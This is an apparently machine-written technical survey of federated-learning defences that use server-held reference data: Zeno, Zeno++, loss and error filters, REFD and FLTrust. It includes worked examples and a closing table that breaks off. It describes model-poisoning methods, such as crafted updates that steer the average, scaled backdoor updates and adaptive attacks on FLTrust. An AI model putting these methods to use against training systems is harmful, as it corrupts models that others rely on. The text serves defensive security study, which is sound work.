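# Server-held reference data as a defence in federated learning, and what happens when it does not match the clients' data

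## Federated learning, malicious clients and the case for giving the server data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices or inside separate organisations. The participants, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients. Google uses the method to predict the next word on its Android keyboard, Gboard, and more than ten drug companies have used it for drug discovery, according to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020). Its main appeal is privacy, because the raw data never leave the client, but this also means the server cannot check whether a client trained on real data, or trained at all.

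One family of defences gives the server a small trusted dataset, which it uses to judge what the clients send. Papers also call this reference dataset a root, auxiliary or validation dataset. How well such a defence works depends on how closely the reference dataset resembles the clients' data, which the server cannot see.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds of three steps each.

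1. The server sends the current parameters $w$ to the clients, or to a random sample of them.
2. Client $i$ starts from $w$ and runs stochastic gradient descent on its own $n_i$ examples. That is, it takes small steps, each computed on a random batch, that lower the loss (the number that measures the model's errors). It arrives at parameters $w_i$ and sends the server its client update, $g_i = w_i - w$.
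3. The server averages the client updates, weighting each by the client's number of examples, and adds the result to the model:

$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{n_i}{N}\,g_i,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha g$$

Here $m$ is the number of clients in the round, $N$ is their total number of examples and $\alpha$ is a step size, equal to 1 in plain FedAvg.

Suppose the model has a single parameter and ten clients hold equally large datasets. Nine honest clients send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4, which average 1.0. The tenth client sends −109. The ten updates sum to 9 − 109 = −100, so the server moves the parameter by their average, −10, which is ten times as large as the honest average and in the opposite direction.

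Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this holds for every weighted average. If client $m$ has weight $\lambda_m$ and wants the server to end up with the vector $U$, it sends

$$g_m=\frac{1}{\lambda_m}\Big(U-\sum_{i<m}\lambda_i g_i\Big)$$

With weights of 1/10 and $U=-10$, this gives −109. An attacker must know the other clients' updates to produce $U$ exactly, but can wreck the model without knowing them by sending any sufficiently large number.

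### What malicious clients send

A malicious client may be a fake one an attacker added or a genuine device the attacker has taken over. Researchers also call it a Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way. Three attacks recur in the experiments.

In label flipping, the client changes the labels of its training examples but not the examples themselves, then trains as usual. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of relabelling every apple as a banana. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses a systematic version in which class $c$ out of $C$ becomes class $C-c-1$. With ten digits, zeros become nines and threes become sixes.

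In sign flipping, the client computes an honest update and reverses the sign of every element. If ten clients each compute an update of 1.0 and one flips its sign, the average falls to 0.8 and training slows down. If six flip, the average is −0.2 and the model gets worse every round.

A backdoor is a narrower attack, in which the client adds training examples that carry a trigger, such as a small logo, and a label of the attacker's choice. The finished model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary inputs does not reveal the backdoor. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) repeats a counterargument from earlier work, that averaging may dilute this kind of poisoning until it has little effect. Attackers can overcome this dilution by multiplying the poisoned update by a large factor before sending it.

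How much these attacks threaten real systems is debatable. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, re-ran published attacks under more realistic conditions and found many of them unstable or dependent on the dataset. They also calculate that, if a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. This is a good reason to doubt experiments with very high malicious shares when the clients are millions of phones, but a weaker one when they are ten organisations that all take part in every round. Few systems come with any protection, however. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that the paper lists offer a robust alternative to averaging.

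### Comparing the clients with one another

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Two such rules, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle of the clients' values, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. In the example with −109, the median is 0.95, and so is the trimmed mean if we drop one value from each end. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved strong error bounds for both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assuming that all clients' data come from one distribution.

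Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, returns a single client's update unchanged. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $m$ clients are malicious. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $m-f-2$ nearest other updates, and it keeps the update with the smallest total. In the example, with $f=1$, the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the smallest total.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built a training method on the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. They point out that minimising the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary average instead. Because the geometric median doesn't square the distances, an update a thousand units away pulls it no harder than an update one unit away.

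All of these rules need an honest majority. If five clients send +1 and five send −1, nothing in the ten numbers reveals which five are honest. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show that a rule can be robust only if $m-2f>0$, and that even then its worst-case squared error is at least

$$\frac{f}{m-2f}\times(\text{variance of the honest updates})$$

With ten clients, the factor is 1/8 if one is malicious and 2 if four are. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, likewise put the largest tolerable share of malicious clients at one half, but this limit applies only "without additional knowledge about the data", which a reference dataset provides.

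The other weakness involves the variance in the formula. Non-IID clients, whose local data follow different distributions, send widely differing updates even when everyone is honest, so a rule that discards outliers discards honest updates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a minimal example in which an odd number of honest clients hold +1 and −1 alternately. The true mean is close to 0, yet Krum and both medians return +1 or −1.

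They also trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 clients and no attacker. Some digits were more common than others, and the data differed between clients. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. In a separate test of an attack, 5 of 25 clients copied one honest client's updates. Accuracy was 92.73% with plain averaging, which has no defence against the attack, but only 37.33% with Krum.

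This weakness is easier to repair than the need for a majority. Karimireddy and colleagues average the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule, which makes the rule's inputs more alike. But one malicious update spoils its whole group, so with groups of two, as Wang and colleagues note, the tolerable share of malicious clients can drop from one half to one quarter. Centered clipping, which shortens updates that lie far from a current estimate of the average, kept 98.78% accuracy in the MNIST test without attackers. Wang and colleagues show that large outliers still bias its result when the clients' data differ.

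### What a reference dataset adds

A server with trusted data can judge each update without relying on agreement among clients. It can train the current model on the reference dataset to obtain a reference update, then check whether a client's update points in the same direction. FLTrust, by Cao and colleagues, weights clients on this basis. The server can also measure whether an update lowers or raises the model's loss on the reference dataset, as the earlier scheme Zeno does.

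If six of ten clients are malicious and send −1, while the four honest clients send +1, the median is −1. If the server has a reference update of 0.8 and accepts only updates with the same sign, it keeps the four honest ones.

In the method of Kritharakis and colleagues, the server evaluates every client's model on the reference dataset, splits the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages only the models from the low-loss group. The method needs just two honest participants, the server and one client. But to justify it, they assume that the loss on the reference dataset stays within a small margin $\delta$ of the loss on the whole population, and they get that margin by drawing the reference examples from the same distribution as the clients' data. The method therefore replaces the assumption of an honest majority with an assumption about the reference dataset. *Enhancing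 Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) likewise notes that filters of this type rely on the quality of the server's auxiliary information.

### Where the data might come from

A reference dataset can be small enough to make by hand. Cao and colleagues consider about 100 examples sufficient and suggest hiring workers to label digits. They report that Google had its own employees type on Gboard to provide data for next-word prediction. A client that the server already trusts could temporarily take over the server's role and use its own data. Public collections cost little, and a program can generate synthetic examples, such as letters drawn from computer fonts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose in *FL-OA* that a third party hold the data, because privacy and regulation make it hard for the server to build the dataset itself.

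The main difficulty is therefore getting data that resemble the clients' data. McMahan and colleagues recommend federated learning for tasks where data from real devices have a clear advantage over the substitutes available in a data centre. They observe that the language of chat messages differs from that of Wikipedia, and that the photos on a phone probably look unlike typical Flickr photos. The tasks that most need federated learning thus tend to be the ones for which a good reference dataset is hardest to find. Even employees typing on the real keyboard are an unrepresentative sample of its users. The server also cannot easily measure the mismatch, since it would have to inspect the clients' data or trust the clients' reports about them.

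### Four kinds of mismatch

Mismatch is a difference between the distribution of the reference dataset and that of the honest clients' pooled data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) classifies differences between clients' data by how common each label is, what the examples of a label look like, and which label the same example receives. This widely used classification also applies to differences between the server's data and the pooled client data, with an extra case for labels that the server's data lacks.

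- Skewed class shares: each digit makes up a tenth of the clients' images, but half of the reference images are zeros.
- Missing classes: the reference dataset has no examples of some classes. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) creates this case by deleting three classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, from the server's data while leaving the clients' data intact. It could easily arise by accident. Kangaroos live only in Australia and in zoos, as *NIPD* (2023), a benchmark for detecting people in camera images, remarks, so street photographs from Europe would contain none.
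- A different domain with the same labels: both sides have a class "building", but the server's buildings are from one region and the clients' from another. Or both have the letter A, printed on the server and handwritten on the phones.
- Conflicting labels: the same input has one label on the server and another among the clients. A hired labeller may mark a message as neutral that the people who send such messages would call angry.

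Reference data from another source, domain or labelling than the clients' are out-of-distribution reference data.

Classes missing from the server's data cause problems beyond class imbalance. If the server has no examples of the digit three, an update that teaches the model to label every three as a six does not hurt the model's performance on the server's data. With the usual cross-entropy loss, every reference example also pushes the model's score for "three" down, so the update from an honest client that holds mostly threes conflicts with the reference update.

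Mismatch is also separate from the differences among clients. *Demystifying the Effects of Non-Independence in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that the terms for those differences originally described a gap between training and test data. Mismatch is a third kind of difference, between the reference dataset and the clients' data as a whole, and it can occur without non-IID clients. If ten clients each hold images of a different digit and the reference dataset holds all ten digits in equal numbers, the clients are as non-IID as they could be, but there is no mismatch. If every client holds the same mix of daytime photographs and the server holds only night-time ones, the clients are alike, but the mismatch is large. Either situation can make an honest update disagree with the reference update, but a better reference dataset fixes only the mismatch.

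### Accuracy and chance level

The experiments mostly report accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. Chance level is the accuracy of uniform random guessing, which is $1/K$ for $K$ classes, or 10% for the ten digits and 1% for CIFAR-100. Cao and colleagues report that an attack tailored to Krum raised a digit classifier's error rate from 0.10 to 0.90, reducing its accuracy to chance level.

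A model that always predicts one class scores that class's share of the test set. If all $K$ classes are equally common, that share is $1/K$, the same as random guessing, so with ten classes an accuracy of 10% does not show whether a model is guessing or has collapsed onto a single answer. The two figures differ when the classes are unequal. MNIST's 10,000 test images include 1,135 ones and 892 fives, so always answering "one" scores 11.35% and always answering "five" scores 8.92%, slightly below chance. Stronger imbalance can hide a serious failure. In the test by Karimireddy and colleagues, the robust rules that scored between 80% and 90% produced models that had learned only the two or three most common digits.

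A model can score far below chance on a balanced test set only if it has learned wrong answers. Kritharakis and colleagues flip the labels across ten classes so that no digit keeps its own label. A model that learned those flipped labels perfectly would score 0%.

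## Zeno, Zeno++ and validation filters: judging an update by its effect on the server's data

The most direct way to use a reference dataset is to try each client update on the current model and check whether the loss on the server's data falls. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) uses this test to defend distributed training in general, where the threat may be an attacker or a machine with faulty memory. Later filters for federated learning use variants of the test and also depend on what the server's data contain.

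### Zeno's score

In Zeno, each client computes a gradient $u$ on one batch of its data. The gradient is the direction in which the client's loss rises fastest, so the server moves the model the opposite way, from $w$ to $w-\gamma u$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The step $-\gamma u$ takes the place of the client update.

1. The server waits until all $m$ clients have sent their gradients.
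2. It draws a few reference examples. Their average loss under parameters $w$ is $f_s(w)$.
3. It scores every gradient:

$$\text{Score}(u,w)=f_s(w)-f_s(w-\gamma u)-\rho\|u\|^2$$

4. It drops the $b$ gradients with the lowest scores, averages the other $m-b$ and takes one step.

The difference $f_s(w)-f_s(w-\gamma u)$ estimates how much the loss would fall if the server applied this gradient alone. The last term, with a small constant $\rho$, penalises large gradients, because a small wrong gradient does less harm and honest gradients can cancel it more easily. The server draws its examples only after the gradients have arrived, so a malicious client cannot tailor its gradient to them.

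The server must set $b$ to at least $q$, the number of malicious clients. The average then has at most $m-q$ places, and there are $m-q$ honest gradients. The highest-scoring gradient scores at least as high as the best honest one, the second-highest at least as high as the second-best honest one, and so on. A malicious gradient can therefore enter the average only if it scores at least as high as some honest gradient. This argument works even with a single honest client.

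### What Zeno's proof requires of the data

The ranking argument concerns only $f_s$, the loss on the server's examples. To draw conclusions about $F$, the loss on the clients' data, the proof assumes that $f_s$ is "an unbiased estimator of the global loss function", or $\mathbb{E}[f_s(w)]=F(w)$. Zeno meets this condition by drawing the server's examples from the same distribution as the clients' data. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) also points out that Zeno depends on this match.

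With this assumption and standard conditions on smoothness and variance, Xie and colleagues proved that the squared length of the gradient of $F$, averaged over $T$ rounds, is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}+2V\cdot\frac{(m-q)(1+b-q)}{(m-b)^2}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $V$ bounds the variance of the honest gradients. The first term shrinks as training goes on, and the second comes from averaging fewer gradients. With 20 clients, 8 of them malicious, the fraction rises from 0.08 at $b=8$ to 0.94 at $b=12$, so overestimating the number of attackers makes the second term much larger.

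Neither term depends on how noisy $f_s$ is, so in theory one reference example per round is enough. But the proof assumes that the server draws a fresh, independent example every round and that its estimate has no systematic error. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a server that reuses the same 100 images for thousands of rounds, even if it drew them from the right distribution.

A second result covers non-IID clients, but it keeps the assumption $\mathbb{E}[f_s(w)]=F(w)$ by supposing that the server is "still aware of the entire dataset". The paper's example is volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out pieces of a dataset it owns. Even then, the bound gains a term of order $b/m$ that more training doesn't remove, because dropping a client can lose data that no other client has. In federated learning the server has no copy of the clients' data, so this result does not apply.

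The Zeno experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Of the 20 clients, 8 or 12 were faulty, and the server scored each round's gradients on four images. When 12 clients sent gradients with the sign reversed, Zeno was the only rule tested that avoided divergence, while plain averaging, the median and Krum all failed. With 8 such clients, plain averaging did surprisingly well because the honest gradients cancelled the reversed ones.

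Zeno also made reasonable progress in a non-IID test with label flipping, where the baselines did much worse, but there too the server had the whole dataset. None of the tests included a mismatch between the server's data and the clients' data. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) lists the need for a validation dataset on the server as Zeno's weakness and calls this requirement impractical in some circumstances.

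### Zeno++: from losses to directions

*Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) adapts the test to asynchronous training, in which the server updates the model as soon as any client's gradient arrives. The server has no set of gradients to rank, and several in a row may come from the same attacker. A slow client may have computed its gradient on an old version of the model. Zeno++ therefore tests each gradient alone, against a fixed threshold.

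It also replaces the score with a cheaper approximation. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f_s(w-\gamma g)\approx f_s(w)-\gamma\langle\nabla f_s(w),g\rangle$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product. Writing $v$ for the server's gradient $\nabla f_s(w)$ and substituting this into Zeno's score gives

$$\text{Score}(g,w)\approx\gamma\langle v,g\rangle-\rho\|g\|^2$$

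The approximation ignores terms of order $\gamma^2\|g\|^2$, but the server no longer has to run the model for every gradient. It reuses $v$ across gradients and refreshes it periodically in the background. In the experiments, it refreshed $v$ every 10 model updates on a batch of 128 images, an average of 12.8 images per update.

When a gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of $v$, so an attacker can't gain influence by sending a very large gradient. The server applies the rescaled gradient if its score is at least $-\gamma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, and discards it otherwise.

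For example, if a model has two parameters and $v=(3,4)$, then $v$ has length 5. With the paper's settings of $\gamma=0.1$, $\rho=0.002$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the threshold is −0.01 and the penalty for every rescaled gradient is 0.002 × 25 = 0.05.

| Gradient sent | After rescaling | $\langle v,g\rangle$ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client: (8, 6) | (4, 3) | 24 | 2.35 | accept |
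| Malicious client, the same gradient times −10: (−80, −60) | (−4, −3) | −24 | −2.45 | reject |
| Honest client with unusual data: (4, −3) | (4, −3) | 0 | −0.05 | reject |

The last client's gradient is at a right angle to the server's. To first order it neither helps nor harms the model on the reference data, yet the server rejects it. Because all rescaled gradients have the length of $v$, the test is really one of direction. A gradient passes if the cosine of its angle to $v$ satisfies

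$$\cos\theta\ \ge\ \frac{\rho}{\gamma}-\frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2}$$

which is 0.016 in the example, or an angle of just under 90 degrees. FLTrust later used the same cosine as a weight.

### What the Zeno++ proof requires, and what it leaves open

Zeno++ has a looser requirement than Zeno. Its theorems assume that "the validation set is close to the training set", which the paper turns into a bound that must hold for all parameters $w$:

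$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_s(w)-\nabla F(w)\|^2\le V_3$$

Let $F_s$ be the expected loss on the distribution that the reference dataset comes from. The left-hand side then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_s-\nabla F_s\|^2+\|\nabla F_s-\nabla F\|^2$$

The first part is sampling noise, which larger batches reduce. The second is the mismatch between the server's data and the clients' data, which stays the same even if the server collects more examples from the same source.

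So the theorem does allow some mismatch, at a price. After $T$ accepted updates, it bounds the average squared gradient of $F$ by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F(w_0)]-F(w_*)}{T\alpha\sqrt{\gamma}}+C\,\frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha}\,(V_3+\epsilon+k^2V_1)$$

Here $C$ is again a constant, $w_0$ is the starting point, $w_*$ is the optimum, and $v$ may be out of date by at most $k$ updates. $V_1$ is an upper bound on the squared gradients, $V_2$ is a lower bound on $\|v\|^2$, and $\alpha$ is any constant for which $\rho\ge\alpha\sqrt{\gamma}\,V_1/V_2$.

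The paper adds that if $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, the whole bound goes to zero, which would make even a large mismatch harmless in the long run. But $T$ counts only accepted updates. A gradient of the same length as $v$ can pass the test only if $\rho/\gamma\le 1+\epsilon/\|v\|^2$, and combining this with the condition on $\rho$ gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha}\ \ge\ \frac{V_1}{V_2+\epsilon}$$

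The factor in front of $V_3$ therefore can't shrink to zero while the server still accepts updates. If $\alpha$ stays fixed and $\gamma$ becomes very small, the theorem requires a penalty so large that no gradient can pass. For a server that accepts updates, the theorem guarantees that the model gets within some distance of a solution, and this distance grows with the mismatch.

The experiments again used matched data. The server held 2,500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images, and ten clients held random shares of the other 47,500. When 8 of the 10 clients sent −10 times their true gradient, Zeno++ learned more slowly but still made progress, while undefended training failed. Kardam, an earlier defence for asynchronous training, also failed, and it rejected nearly 99% of honest gradients. Training on the server's 2,500 images alone gave poor results, so Zeno++ was getting useful information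 from the clients.

Still, Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest gradients. That is a high rate when the server's data are a random sample of the same collection, and it leaves little room for the server's data to differ from the clients'.

### How mismatch makes an honest client look malicious

Although neither paper tested a mismatch, the first-order score shows what one would do. The gain that the server expects from a gradient $u$ is

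$$\gamma\langle\nabla F_s,u\rangle=\gamma\langle\nabla F,u\rangle+\gamma\langle\nabla F_s-\nabla F,u\rangle$$

The first term on the right is the real gain on the honest clients' pooled data, and the second is an error due to the mismatch. If the error is negative and outweighs the gain, the server will reject a useful gradient.

A missing class can cause this, as in the earlier case of a server without threes. For a numerical example, suppose a model of the digits one, two and three ignores its input and has one adjustable number per class. Softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. All three start at 0, so each class has probability 1/3. The reference dataset contains equal numbers of ones and twos but no threes. Three honest clients hold only ones, only twos and only threes, respectively. A malicious client also holds only ones but reverses the sign of its gradient. With cross-entropy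 loss, a client's gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the class shares in its data. The loss on the reference data starts at $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$, and a step with $\gamma=1$ changes it as follows.

| Client | Gradient | Loss after the step | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ones | (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.052 | 0.047 |
| Honest, twos | (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) | 1.052 | 0.047 |
| Honest, threes | (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) | 1.552 | −0.453 |
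| Malicious, ones with the sign reversed | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 1.362 | −0.263 |

All four gradients are equally long, so the penalty doesn't affect their order. With $b=1$, Zeno drops the honest client that holds the threes and keeps the attacker. The direction test has the same problem, because the server's gradient, (−1/6, −1/6, 1/3), points in exactly the opposite direction to the gradient of the client with threes.

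The filter harms the model even without an attacker. The three honest gradients average to zero because the model's probabilities already match the class shares in the pooled data. But if the server drops one gradient as a precaution, the average of the other two is (−1/6, −1/6, 1/3), and the step makes the model less likely to answer "three".

The conflict is weaker in a real network, because much of what it learns from threes, such as how to detect strokes and curves, also helps with other digits. But if the reference data lack a class, the filter still tends to reject the same clients every round, and they may be the only ones that have that class. When the clients are alike and the reference data match theirs, the honest clients that the filter rejects vary at random from round to round, which mostly slows training.

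### Rejecting clients by validation error or loss

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks against Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, then tested two validation filters as possible defences. Zeno tests each gradient separately, whereas these filters measure how much a client changes the combined result. For each client, the server uses its existing aggregation rule to compute one global model with that client and one without it, then compares the two on its validation data.

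- Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) calculates the error rate of A minus that of B.
- Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) does the same with the loss.

The server removes the $c$ clients with the largest differences, where $c$ is an upper bound on the number of malicious clients, and aggregates the rest. A combined version, Union, removes every client that either filter would remove.

The main test used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a simple linear classifier for MNIST. The server's validation data were 100 examples drawn uniformly from the test set. Without an attack, the error rates were 0.14 with Krum, 0.12 with the trimmed mean and 0.13 with the median. With an attack they were:

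| Server's rule | Attack designed for | No filter | ERR | LFR | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

LFR eliminated the attack's effect on the trimmed mean, but the model trained with Krum still misclassified almost half of the test images with both filters on. In several cases a filter raised the error rate, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest clients.

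Part of the problem is probably that the server leaves out only one client at a time. The attack on Krum places the malicious models close together, so if the server leaves one out, Krum can pick a near-copy. Models A and B are then almost the same, and the filter detects no harm. ERR is also coarse, because with 100 examples the error rate moves in steps of 0.01, and leaving out one client in a hundred may not change any prediction.

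In introducing FLTrust, Cao and colleagues cited these results as evidence that this way of using the server's data is "not effective in many cases". Three of the four had worked on the filters themselves, so they were judging their own work. The table supports their conclusion, at least for ERR and for any filter combined with Krum. The validation examples came from the same distribution as the test data, so mismatch can't explain the filters' problems. Fang and colleagues also warned that the filters would make the model slower to adapt to new data, because the server might mistake clients with such data for attackers.

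### REFD: looking at predictions instead of loss

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Fabricated Flips*, took a different approach with a defence called REFD. They had developed two attacks for an attacker with no data at all, which train on artificial images. One attack makes the model unsure of its answers, and the other biases it towards a single class. REFD looks for these two symptoms. The server runs each client's model on the reference dataset and calculates:

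- a balance value $B=1/\text{std}(A)$, where $A$ lists how many reference examples the model assigns to each class and std is the standard deviation ($B$ is set to 1 if all counts are equal);
- a confidence value $V$, the probability that the model gives to its top answer, averaged over the reference examples.

The D-score combines them, with a weight $\alpha$ that the paper sets to 1:

$$D=(1+\alpha^2)\,\frac{B\,V}{\alpha^2B+V}$$

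The server drops the clients with the lowest D-scores and averages the rest.

Suppose there are 1,000 reference images, 100 for each of ten digits. An honest model assigns 90 images to each of five digits and 110 to each of the others, with an average confidence of 0.8. The standard deviation of these counts is 10, so $B=0.1$ and $D=0.18$. A biased model that assigns 550 images to one digit and 50 to each of the others, with the same confidence, has $D=0.013$. A model as balanced as the honest one but with a confidence of only 0.2 still has $D=0.13$. With raw counts like these, $D$ is much more sensitive to bias than to low confidence.

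The experiments compared REFD with Bulyan, a robust rule that selects updates as Krum does and then takes a trimmed mean. There were 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and the server sampled ten per round and dropped two. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of fashion items in ten classes, REFD kept accuracy above 70% under both attacks when the clients' data differed most, against about 40% for Bulyan. When the clients' data differed moderately, REFD's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the unattacked 82% under the biasing attack and about 10 points lower under the other. On CIFAR-10, the small network reached only 50% without an attack. REFD stayed close to that under attack, while Bulyan reached about 22%. REFD had little advantage when the clients' data was identically distributed.

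REFD did worse than other defences against Min-Max, an attack that shifts the average of the honest updates as far as possible without standing out. Huang and colleagues expected this because such an attack barely changes balance or confidence. They recommend REFD only in combination with other defences.

REFD's reported results used the full test set of 10,000 images as the reference dataset, and the same images measured the final accuracy. Using 1,000 images instead made no significant difference, so size seems not to matter much. The effect of the dataset's composition was not tested, although REFD explicitly requires correct labels and equal class sizes. The score does not use the labels, so conflicting labels would do no direct harm.

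Skewed class shares in the reference data would mislead the filter. If 500 of the 1,000 reference images are zeros, a perfectly accurate model with a confidence of 0.8 scores only 0.015, about the same as the biased model above. A model that mistakes 200 of those zeros for other digits, spread evenly, scores 0.029, so the filter would rank the worse model higher.

### Newer filters keep the assumption

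Recent loss-based filters have mostly addressed a different weakness, the need to know how many clients are malicious. Neither the clustering method of Kritharakis and colleagues nor *FedGreed* (2025) needs that number. *FedGreed* chooses how many clients' models to use each round, which takes up to one evaluation of the server's loss per client. But *FedGreed*'s robustness still depends on the server's loss being "a reasonably good approximation of the target population loss", much as Zeno's did in 2018.

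The Zeno++ score is still in use. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* notes that the threshold is hard to choose if the server doesn't know how many clients are malicious or how much the clients' data differ. It instead drops a fixed share of the updates, those with the lowest scores, and computes the scores with reference data from a different source than the clients' data.

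## FLTrust: the algorithm and what its proof assumes

FLTrust weights each update by how closely its direction matches that of the reference update, instead of accepting or rejecting it as Zeno++ does. The server doesn't need a threshold or an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

### One round

1. The clients train and return their updates $g_i$, as in FedAvg.
2. Meanwhile the server runs the same training procedure on the reference dataset, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The result is the reference update $g_0$.
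3. For each client, the server computes the cosine of the angle between the two updates and sets negative values to zero. This gives the trust score:

$$c_i=\frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|},\qquad TS_i=\max(c_i,0)$$

4. The server rescales every client update to the length of $g_0$, averages the rescaled updates with the trust scores as weights, and moves the model:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha g$$

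The trust score limits the influence of updates that point the wrong way. Rescaling shortens updates that are too long and also lengthens short ones. Cao and colleagues intend the lengthening, because they expect short updates to come mostly from honest clients, and giving those more weight reduces the attackers' share of the combined update. Unlike FedAvg, FLTrust ignores how many examples a client says it has, so a client gains nothing by lying about that number.

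The average does not include the reference update, so the formula, which divides by the sum of the trust scores, is undefined if every score is zero. In that case, Perifanis and Pavlidis's (2026) own implementation of FLTrust, tested in *Federated Art Chase*, applies the reference update.

### A worked example

Suppose the model has two parameters and the reference update is $g_0=(3,4)$, which has length 5. Two honest and two malicious clients send the following updates.

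| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (8, 6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| B, honest | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| C, malicious | (−80, −60) | −0.96 | 0 | (−4, −3) |
| D, malicious | (100, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (5, 0) |

The trust scores add up to 2.36, so the global update is

$$g=\frac{0.96\,(4,3)+0.80\,(0,5)+0.60\,(5,0)}{2.36}\approx(2.90,\ 2.92)$$

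A plain average of the four updates would be (7, −13.25), which moves the second parameter the wrong way. FLTrust ignores C. It gives D a quarter of the total weight but cuts D's update from length 100 to length 5. FLTrust would also ignore the honest client from the Zeno++ example that sent (4, −3), because that update is at a right angle to the reference update and would get a trust score of 0.

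Two general facts follow from the formula. Every rescaled update has the length of $g_0$, so their weighted average can't be longer than $g_0$. And its inner product with $g_0$ is

$$\langle g,g_0\rangle=\|g_0\|^2\,\frac{\sum_i TS_i^2}{\sum_i TS_i}>0$$

The global update therefore lies within 90 degrees of the reference update, whatever the clients send. This limit protects the server when the reference update is good, but it also stops the clients from correcting a reference update that points the wrong way.

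### Results with matched data

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, counting two versions of MNIST separately. To create differences between clients, they split the clients into as many groups as there are classes. They sent each example to the group for its own class with probability $q$, and otherwise to another group at random. With ten classes, $q=0.1$ makes the clients' data alike (MNIST-0.1), while $q=0.5$ gives each group a surplus of one digit (MNIST-0.5). Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from cancer patients, also used $q=0.5$. The sixth dataset, HAR, holds phone sensor readings from 30 people doing six activities, with each person as a client.

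Most tests used 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and all clients took part in every round. The reference dataset had 100 examples. In the main tests, the experimenters drew these uniformly at random from the clients' own clean data and then removed them from the clients. This matches the reference data to the clients' data about as closely as possible, but a real server couldn't do it because it can't see the clients' data.

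The attacks included label flipping, one attack designed for Krum, one for the trimmed mean and the median, and an adaptive attack designed for FLTrust. The adaptive attacker knows everything, including the reference update and all honest updates. Because FLTrust rescales updates, the attacker gains nothing by changing their length and searches only over directions. The goal is to push the global update as far as possible against the direction it would have taken without the attack. The attacker makes small random changes to each malicious update to estimate which way to turn it.

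The table gives the share of test examples that each model misclassified. "Worst" means the highest error under any of these four attacks. The last column shows whichever of Krum, the trimmed mean and the median had the lowest worst-case error.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst | Best other robust rule, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
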